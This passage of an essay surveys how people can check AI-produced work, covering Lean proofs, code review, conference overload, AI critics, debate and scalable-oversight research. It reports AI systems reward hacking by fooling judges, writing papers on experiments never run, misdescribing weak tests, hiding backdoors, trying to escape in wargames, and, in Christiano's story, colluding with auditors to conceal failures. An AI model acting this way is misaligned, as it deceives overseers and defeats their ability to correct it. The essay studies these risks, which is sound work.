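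Osmani says that teams with disciplined engineering practices fared as badly as the rest. These teams might have done better if poor review were the main cause. Osmani says they fared badly because the volume overwhelmed them too.

CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 320 pull requests written partly by AI with 150 written only by people. The AI group had about 1.7 times as many issues, and security issues were 1.5 to 2 times as common. The comparison covers code as submitted, so it can't show how many of the issues reviewers missed or whether any caused an outage. Osmani points out that CodeRabbit has an interest in the result because it sells products to teams with these problems.

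The most direct evidence that weaker review does harm predates AI agents. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects, which found that participation in review predicted how many defects turned up after release. This is a correlation, and code that attracts little discussion may also have other problems, such as an author who has left the project.

A company could connect harm to review today by tracing each incident to the change that caused it, then recording who reviewed that change and how long the fault went unnoticed. Bodkin and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Chan and colleagues for AI developers to do something like this. The figures Osmani reports don't include how long faults went unnoticed.

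The company would also need to know how it had reviewed the changes that caused no trouble. Suppose 13% of all changes merge without review but cause 30% of the incidents. An unreviewed change is then almost three times as likely to cause an incident as a reviewed one. This comparison might still understate the value of review, because programmers are more likely to skip it for changes that look safe.

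## Cases from mathematics and science

When a software team merges a change that nobody has read, it has to rely on tests, which cover only some of the inputs. But if someone writes a mathematical proof in the programming language Lean, a computer can check every step, and the theorem then holds for every case it covers. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems faster than people could read the solutions. Mathematics is therefore the best place to see how checking works when it keeps up with AI.

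### What Lean checks

A Lean proof consists of a theorem stated in Lean's notation and a derivation in which each step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems. The kernel, a small part of the software, checks each step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Persuasive explanations, which misled many human judges in experiments, do not affect this check.

According to Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026), a proof assistant such as Lean establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used. It can't check whether that statement is the one people cared about. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn their fellow mathematicians in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a certificate doesn't guarantee that "the statement means what you think it means".

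Suppose an AI system offers a proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. It states the theorem like this:

```lean
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p - q ≤ 2
```

In words, for every whole number N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with p − q at most 2. This looks like the twin prime conjecture, but when Lean subtracts whole numbers of this type, the answer never goes below zero, so 11 − 101 is 0. Any two different primes therefore satisfy the last condition if p is the smaller one. A student could prove the statement in a few lines, and Lean would accept the proof, but it would show nothing about twin primes.

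A mathematician who knows about this trap can find the mistake in a minute, because it is in the statement, not the derivation. Anyone checking the work also has to read the definitions the statement uses, and use Lean to list the axioms the proof depends on, since an author could assume the hard part as an axiom. Together, the statement, definitions and list of axioms are usually far shorter than the proof.

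In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a family of functions that describe patterns in the primes. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. Mathematicians can state the ordinary Riemann hypothesis in a few lines of Lean.

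Lean also makes it safer to divide up work. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how an automated checker lets people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that every piece is right. Two changes to the booking site can each pass their own tests and still be dangerous together, whereas Lean's kernel also checks the combined proof.

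### Two proofs from autumn 2026

In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time, so they are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at their peak. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved this local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, whereas people had proved it only in two dimensions. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem about how little space a shape can take up if a needle can point in every direction inside it.

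OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese site DoNews. A few years earlier, translating a hard proof into Lean was a major project. Lee gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to check a proof. Its many contributors finished 19 months later, in July 2022.

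Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, writes that this kind of translation went from possible to easy in six months. He and his collaborators translated a 145-page paper of his into 270,000 lines of Lean in about 36 hours, and a well-known theorem about the equations of fluid flow into 414,000 lines in about 48 hours.

In the economic model of Catalini and colleagues, computing power lowers the cost of automating a task but not the cost of verifying it. In mathematics it has lowered both. The usual worry that an AI checker might make the same mistakes as the AI it checks also applies less here. AI may write both the proof and the Lean version, but Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so it doesn't share the AI's mistakes. If the AI misunderstands the problem, however, it can write a formal statement that doesn't match the problem,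 and somebody has to notice the mismatch.

The second proof concerns a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are bits (0 or 1) and whose values stay between 0 and 1. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies much at all, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it, however many bits there are.

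The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Take an example from PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026):

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₃ changes *f* by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02.

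Polynomials like this describe how likely a quantum computer is to answer yes to a question about its input. If some bit always has enough influence, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the polynomial hardly varies. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs. The conjecture therefore implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs.

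The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its own research system on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case that August then read the full proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter exposition for other experts.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he hasn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believes it because of the Lean certificate and because experts have understood it. He had reason to want both, since in 2019 he wrote about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

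The theorem was correct, but Lean and the experts could not stop people from misreading it. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told his 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". As Aaronson points out, the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. It does not affect Shor's algorithm, which could let quantum computers factor large numbers quickly. That algorithm relies on inputs with a repeating pattern, so the theorem does not apply to it.

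OpenAI announced two other results alongside the local smoothing result. One disproves the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how hard a basic problem in logic is. Hundreds of papers had relied on it to argue that other tasks were hard too. The disproof is written in Lean, but researchers now have to work out which of those tasks they can speed up, and by how much.

The other result concerns the mathematical foundations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. 杨 reports Lean versions of the two mathematical results, which Lean had already checked. People had to check the physics result themselves, and experts, including at least one Nobel laureate, were still reviewing it.

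### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had published 372 results at once, after giving its model about 4,000 open problems. It counted 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) looked at the results four days after OpenAI published them.

Only 42% of the 372 proofs came with a complete Lean certificate, so readers had to check the other 216 or so in some other way. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics, and those 17 are less than 5% of the total. But these flaws had come to light in just four days, when hardly anyone had read the proofs. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

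The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs. One of them, which had a Lean certificate, settled the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving it for as long as he had known her. She told him the text felt like it was by "someone who's on psychedelics", and complained that it named earlier results without explaining their use.

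OpenAI seems to agree that mathematicians need more than a correct proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it describes its later manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. It had already promised, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI.

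Mathematicians have since made quick progress with at least one of the 372, a proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist. Number theorists had spent decades trying to rule out these zeros, which are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of the primes. Within a month, mathematicians had posted a series of simpler proofs, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. Ben Green of Oxford found an especially elegant version by talking to OpenAI's Astra model, and said he claimed no human originality. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages.

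Bryce Kerr, who wrote another of the simpler proofs, generally doesn't read papers written by AI directly. He asks AI to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author about a paper. This is a fairly safe way to rely on AI, because he will probably notice a wrong explanation when he tries to turn it into a proof.

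Mathematicians can therefore come to understand a proof after it has been shown to be correct, at least where specialists care enough. Many people were waiting for an answer to the Landau-Siegel problem. With a less famous result, it may take much longer for somebody to work out what the method is good for. Until then, other mathematicians can safely cite the theorem, but they won't know which related problems the method might solve or where it would fail.

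### Conferences with more papers than they can judge

Until recently, anyone who wrote a correct proof of a hard theorem almost certainly understood it, so conference reviewers could judge the paper and assume its author understood the proof. Osano describes the same habit in university exams, where lecturers marked correct procedure because it was easy to mark and treated it as evidence of understanding. When AI can supply the procedure, it is much weaker evidence that the student understands.

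STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for this reason. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The new rules are an experiment:

- Nobody may submit more than five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. For the 2026 conference, STOC had hidden the names from reviewers.
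- Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

In November 2026 the public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. If the same reviewers worked the same hours, each paper would get less than half as much time as before.

The video is meant to evaluate something the paper no longer shows, but it is a limited test because an author could rehearse an explanation written by AI. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but they would take more of the reviewers' time, which the conference is short of. Making names public gives authors a reason to be careful, though reviewers may then favour people they have heard of. Lean doesn't solve the committee's problem either, because even if every paper came with a certificate, somebody would still have to decide which theorems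 were worth presenting.

ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, had a similar problem earlier. Gan and Gan report that its submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. In the same year, ICLR began requiring authors to review and more than doubled its list of reviewers. But the requirement didn't cover area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Their number grew by only 31.9%, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

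The number of reviewers at ICLR had more than kept up, but there were now too few people to make sense of the reviews. Gan and Gan found the same pattern at NeurIPS, another large conference. These figures describe workload and can't show whether decisions got worse, and they don't show how much of the growth came from AI.

For 2027, ICLR is limiting submissions from groups in which no author is on the program committee. The year before, it rejected a quarter of these papers without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. ICLR says many of them clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content, but many were excellent. The limit is easy to apply because nobody has to read the papers, but for the same reason it will keep out some good work.

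### Experiments run by AI

Lean would help little in checking most ICLR papers, because they report experiments. A proof can't establish that a researcher ran an experiment as described, or that it would give the same result on other data.

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did the research themselves. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic scored their methods on a scale with a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers:

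share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

The agents had more time than the people did, perhaps ten times as much if each person worked a 40-hour week. A more important limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents scored extremely well, but the score measured success in a smaller setting. Researchers wanted a method for supervising the models that companies use, and they could find out whether this one worked there only by trying it on larger models.

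Part of a high score may come just from trying many ideas against one measure, as with picking the best of many investment funds. Agents can try far more ideas than people can in the same time.

Reports of experiments can also be misleading. Suppose an AI system tests a useless method 20 times, and each test has a 5% chance of making the method look good by luck. The chance that at least one test does so is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the system writes a paper about only that test, the paper may be clear, well organised and accurate about everything it mentions. A reviewer would need the logs to find out about the other 19 tests.

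Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this fault and three others in two open-source AI systems that carry out whole research projects: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, and misusing measures of performance. Their controlled experiments found several of these faults, of varying severity, and they warn that people could easily overlook them. The faults were far easier to detect with access to the code and logs than from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require the code and logs for research done by AI, so that reviewers can evaluate the process as well as the result.

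*BadScientist* (2025) tested a more extreme case, in which an AI agent wrote papers about experiments it had never run. AI reviewers scored many of these papers high enough for acceptance, often even when they raised concerns about a paper's integrity in the same review. The human experts who rated teaching videos also noticed more errors than they acted on. The reviewers in this experiment were AI models from 2025, so it doesn't show how often human reviewers or newer models would accept such papers.

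AI is also making one kind of replication much easier. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark 15 months later. A journal could now rerun every computational paper that comes with its code, which would expose many invented results. But a rerun would also reproduce errors such as leaked test data, and if a paper reported only the one successful test out of 20, that test might succeed again on the same data.

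### What decides whether a field can keep up

Scientists who use AI seem to produce ideas faster than they can test them. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, some of whom work for Google, conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking become bottlenecks.

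A long list of untested hypotheses does little harm while everyone treats them as untested. It may help scientists, who can choose the most promising ones to test. But somebody who can't wait for the test may accept a hypothesis because the argument for it sounds good.

That danger depends partly on how much it costs to repeat an experiment. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. A test confirms 80% of the true ones and, by mistake, 5% of the false ones. It therefore confirms 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones, so 36% of the confirmed hypotheses are false. If scientists repeat the test on those 125 with new data, they confirm 64 of the true hypotheses and about two of the false ones, so just over 3% of the hypotheses that pass both tests are false.

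A laboratory will routinely do the second round if each test runs overnight, but probably won't if each test takes three years and a few million dollars. In that case, other people will start using the results of the first round. A better AI system can lower the error rate by proposing hypotheses that are more often true, but it can't shorten a trial that has to wait for a disease to progress.

Fast experiments can let people evaluate AI work they don't understand. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI system and asks them to make it run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People can time the program without following the model's reasoning,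 but they have to trust the correctness checks, which have the same limits as other tests of AI-written code.

Some work can therefore be much easier to check than other work in the same field. A biologist can soon find out whether a newly designed protein binds to its target, but may wait decades to learn whether a drug based on it causes cancer. An economist can have AI rerun a published analysis in minutes, but can't repeat the recession that produced the data. Formal checking also covers only part of a field. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but they can't prove that the specification includes everything it should.

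AI safety research is badly placed on all of these counts. Nobody has formally stated what it means for an AI system to behave well, so Lean can't check whether one does. Experiments on small models are quick and cheap to repeat, but the agents' best method shows that the results may not carry over to the models people use. Researchers also can't safely run a decisive test for the most serious failures, such as a capable system that misbehaves only when the stakes are high.

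## Experiments on using AI to check AI

People can ask another AI system to find faults in work that no program can check and no quick experiment can test. This is the main reply to the claim that human evaluation must fail. As AI gets better at producing work, it should also get better at finding faults, and people may only need to understand its objections.

Researchers have tested three ways of using AI to check AI, each of which could be applied to the booking site's cancellation function. In the first, an AI critic could tell the owner that the code never uses the customer's name. In the second, a debate, one AI system would argue that the function is safe, another would argue that it isn't, and the owner would decide which was right. In the third, a developer could train the model to write its functions so clearly that even a weak checker can see whether they include a permission check.

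### A critic that points out flaws

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that critiques code. OpenAI paid programmers to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The programmers also ran an existing critic model on the code and were supposed to use only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT.

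In one example, a user wanted a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get around this with a similarly named folder such as `/safedir2`, whose path also starts with `/safedir`.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When ChatGPT had made the bugs itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

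A critic helps only if the judge can use its criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge whether stronger ones had solved programming and logic problems correctly. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge often summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

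AI reviewers can also be too strict. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 of them on pairs of chip designs, one correct and one faulty. Their main failing was rejecting correct designs rather than missing bugs. On the hardest pairs, the best reviewer judged both designs correctly only 77% of the time. The reviewers also missed real bugs more often than their results on artificial bugs suggested.

An AI model can correctly reject a faulty program but give the wrong explanation. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined cases where five AI models had rightly rejected faulty programs. The models almost always described the symptoms correctly, but they named the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the set of programs. A programmer who checked the stated cause and found nothing wrong might dismiss a real bug.

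### Two AIs arguing before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, each trying to convince a human judge. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Early experiments on debate had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about stories. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. In those experiments, a stronger single adviser made judges less accurate because they agreed with it more often, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). When judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't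 consistently help.

Carro and colleagues tested AI debate on people. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar topic, such as mirror life, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, each participant questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

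This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, the final nine-point difference could be due to chance. Combining several people's answers, with more weight on the confident ones, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5% and made no significant difference for most of the others. AI judges outperformed human judges in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). After a debate, human judges reached 70.1% accuracy, and AI judges playing the part of similar people reached 78.5%.

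Developers can also use debate during training, where a model has many chances to learn how to fool its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve math problems as "Alice" and criticise the solutions as "Bob". A weaker Gemini model then voted eight times on whether Alice was right. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

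Without Bob, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it directly for correct answers. The lack of a decline after the peak matters more than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

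But Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early experiments, Bob's critiques got longer and longer, and Bob won almost every time because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge unless developers add limits of this kind.

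### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Instead of helping the judge, a developer can make the work easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that a model trained only to get the right answers to school math problems wrote solutions that people struggled to check. They tried a different kind of training, which repeats three steps:

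1. They train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. They train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that it learns to resist the latest tricks.

The training aims to produce a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every incorrect one, however hard the sneaky prover tries to fool it. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a small model had checked them during training, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The same training can therefore make a model's work clearer or its mistakes harder to see, and the developer needs problems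 with known answers to reward clear, correct work instead of hidden mistakes.

Training the prover to write clear solutions also made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Their prover got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The original solutions were correct 57.0% of the time and the rewritten ones 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a version of the older method.

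The second model is meant to keep the first model's answer even when it is wrong, so a good checker is still needed to reject the 43% of answers that are wrong. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

### AI review in use

Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third would have been a real gain. But Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

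The gain is also small compared with the growth in code. If a company produces eight times as much code with the same rate of bugs, and an AI reviewer catches a third of the bugs that would otherwise get through, more than five times as many bugs will get through as before. The reviewer may also do worse on code that Claude wrote, if it has the same blind spots.

In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in some of the world's most important software systems. This shows that AI can find dangerous faults that people had overlooked, but it doesn't show how many faults the model missed.

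Anthropic says the main difficulty in cyber defence has shifted from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them fast enough. A company that uses AI to check its code may therefore need more people to fix bugs, even if it needs fewer to find them.

### Mistakes that checkers share

A company might hope to catch what one AI reviewer misses by adding another. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then

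share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses | Faults missed by the first reviewer that the second also misses | Faults missed by both (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 55 |
| 1 | 100% | 100 |

Adding more AI reviewers doesn't help catch faults that no current model can detect. If these make up 5% of all faults, a hundred models will still miss them.

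AI models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

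*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

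A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models chose.

These studies may exaggerate the problem for other kinds of work. Some multiple-choice questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, or an incorrect answer key, and people would make the same mistakes on those. Reviewers who look for faults in code or a scientific paper can differ in many more ways.

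Reviews of scientific papers suggest that AI reviewers are more similar to one another than human reviewers are, but still useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for an AI and a human. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. A journal would therefore lose little variety by replacing one human reviewer with an AI, but a lot by replacing all of them.

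Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of AI reviews on code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude, with 150 errors planted in them. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair may have done better only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 weren't significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song also had to exclude some records, including one set of reviews that might not have been the model's unedited output.

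Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" because the checkers have the same blind spots, and their economic model depends on how large this effect is. The evidence supports a substantial but not total effect. A second model finds extra faults, but fewer than it would if the two models' mistakes were independent.

### When the gap in ability grows

In most of these experiments, the checker was about as capable as the system it checked, or somewhat weaker. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to catch it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win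 about 10 games out of 11.

Engels and colleagues also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to work. Three stages that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together only 73% of the time. The table shows their estimates for a 400-point gap with the best number of stages:

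| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge could get 50% by flipping a coin. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

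These estimates show a trend in simplified games and don't predict how often oversight would fail in a real company. The models were following instructions to deceive, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. In the code game, stronger models won more often mostly because their hidden faults worked, not because the faults were harder to spot. In the other three games, greater general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent.

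A developer can narrow the capability gap between a model and its checker by using the most capable model it trusts as the checker. But Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this holds, a more capable checker may miss more of the faults that the other model misses.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The reasons a model gives for its work may not be its real ones. For example, a model might write an easy test because its own code would fail a harder one, then describe the test as thorough. Its internal activity might still reveal the real reason.

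Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, are building tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Monitors built on these tools could catch mistakes that other AI checkers miss, because they would use different evidence. But the translations can be wrong, and most people who read them have no independent way to check.

### What people still have to judge

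Someone still has to decide when to trust an AI checker. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each AI judge's verdicts with ground truth separately for every model it judges, because a judge can be accurate about one model and too generous to another. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

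The owner of the booking site could ask an expert to read 100 changes that the AI reviewer passed and 100 that it rejected, without telling the expert which were which. Both groups matter because a programmer who only follows up the reviewer's warnings will learn about its false alarms but not the faults it missed. If the expert finds nothing wrong with the 100 passed changes, up to 3% of all passed changes could still be faulty, by the rule of three. The owner should repeat the test after switching the model that writes the code or the one that reviews it.

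This depends on having an expert who can judge the code unaided, and a company with a good automated checker has less reason to keep its staff in practice, as in Gan and Gan's model. The work must also be something an expert can judge. Most experiments on critics and debate used questions with known answers, because researchers couldn't otherwise tell whether the judge was right. Elasky and colleagues say it is still only a hypothesis that their results carry over to work a program can't verify.

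There is no known correct answer against which to check an AI critic's review of a ten-year business strategy. A company could test the critic on strategies from 15 years ago and see whether it identifies the ones that failed, provided it didn't learn the outcomes in training. Its managers would then have to decide whether today's strategy is similar enough to the old ones for those results to show how well the critic can judge it.

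## Scenarios in which failed evaluation leads to slow loss of control

Managers who can't tell whether an AI system's ten-year strategy is sound could follow it and judge it by the profits. Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a short story about a world where people run almost everything this way. ("Outer alignment" is the problem of giving an AI system a goal that matches what people want.) By the end, people have lost control even though every report they receive is still good.

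Readers can use a scenario to check whether each event would plausibly lead to the next and to find out what has to be true for the ending to follow, but it can't show how likely that ending is. Extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Four independent premises that are each 70% likely have only a 24% chance of all being true. In *What failure looks like*, an earlier essay on the same danger, Christiano (2019) accepted that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

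### Christiano's story

The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, write code, choose investments and design military drones. At first people can follow what the systems are doing. Then the factory designs become too complicated for anyone to tell why one robot is better than another, or whether a cheaper design will break sooner. The arguments for an investment depend on strange predictions about the economy over the next six months.

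People therefore start to judge the AI's work by its results. They know that companies pay their shareholders, that customers like the products, and that American cities survive in war games.

Some of these results turn out to be false. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it look fine. People fix these problems fairly easily. They penalise an adviser heavily if a fraud comes to light later, and they use satellites to check on the city. The AI systems then learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year.

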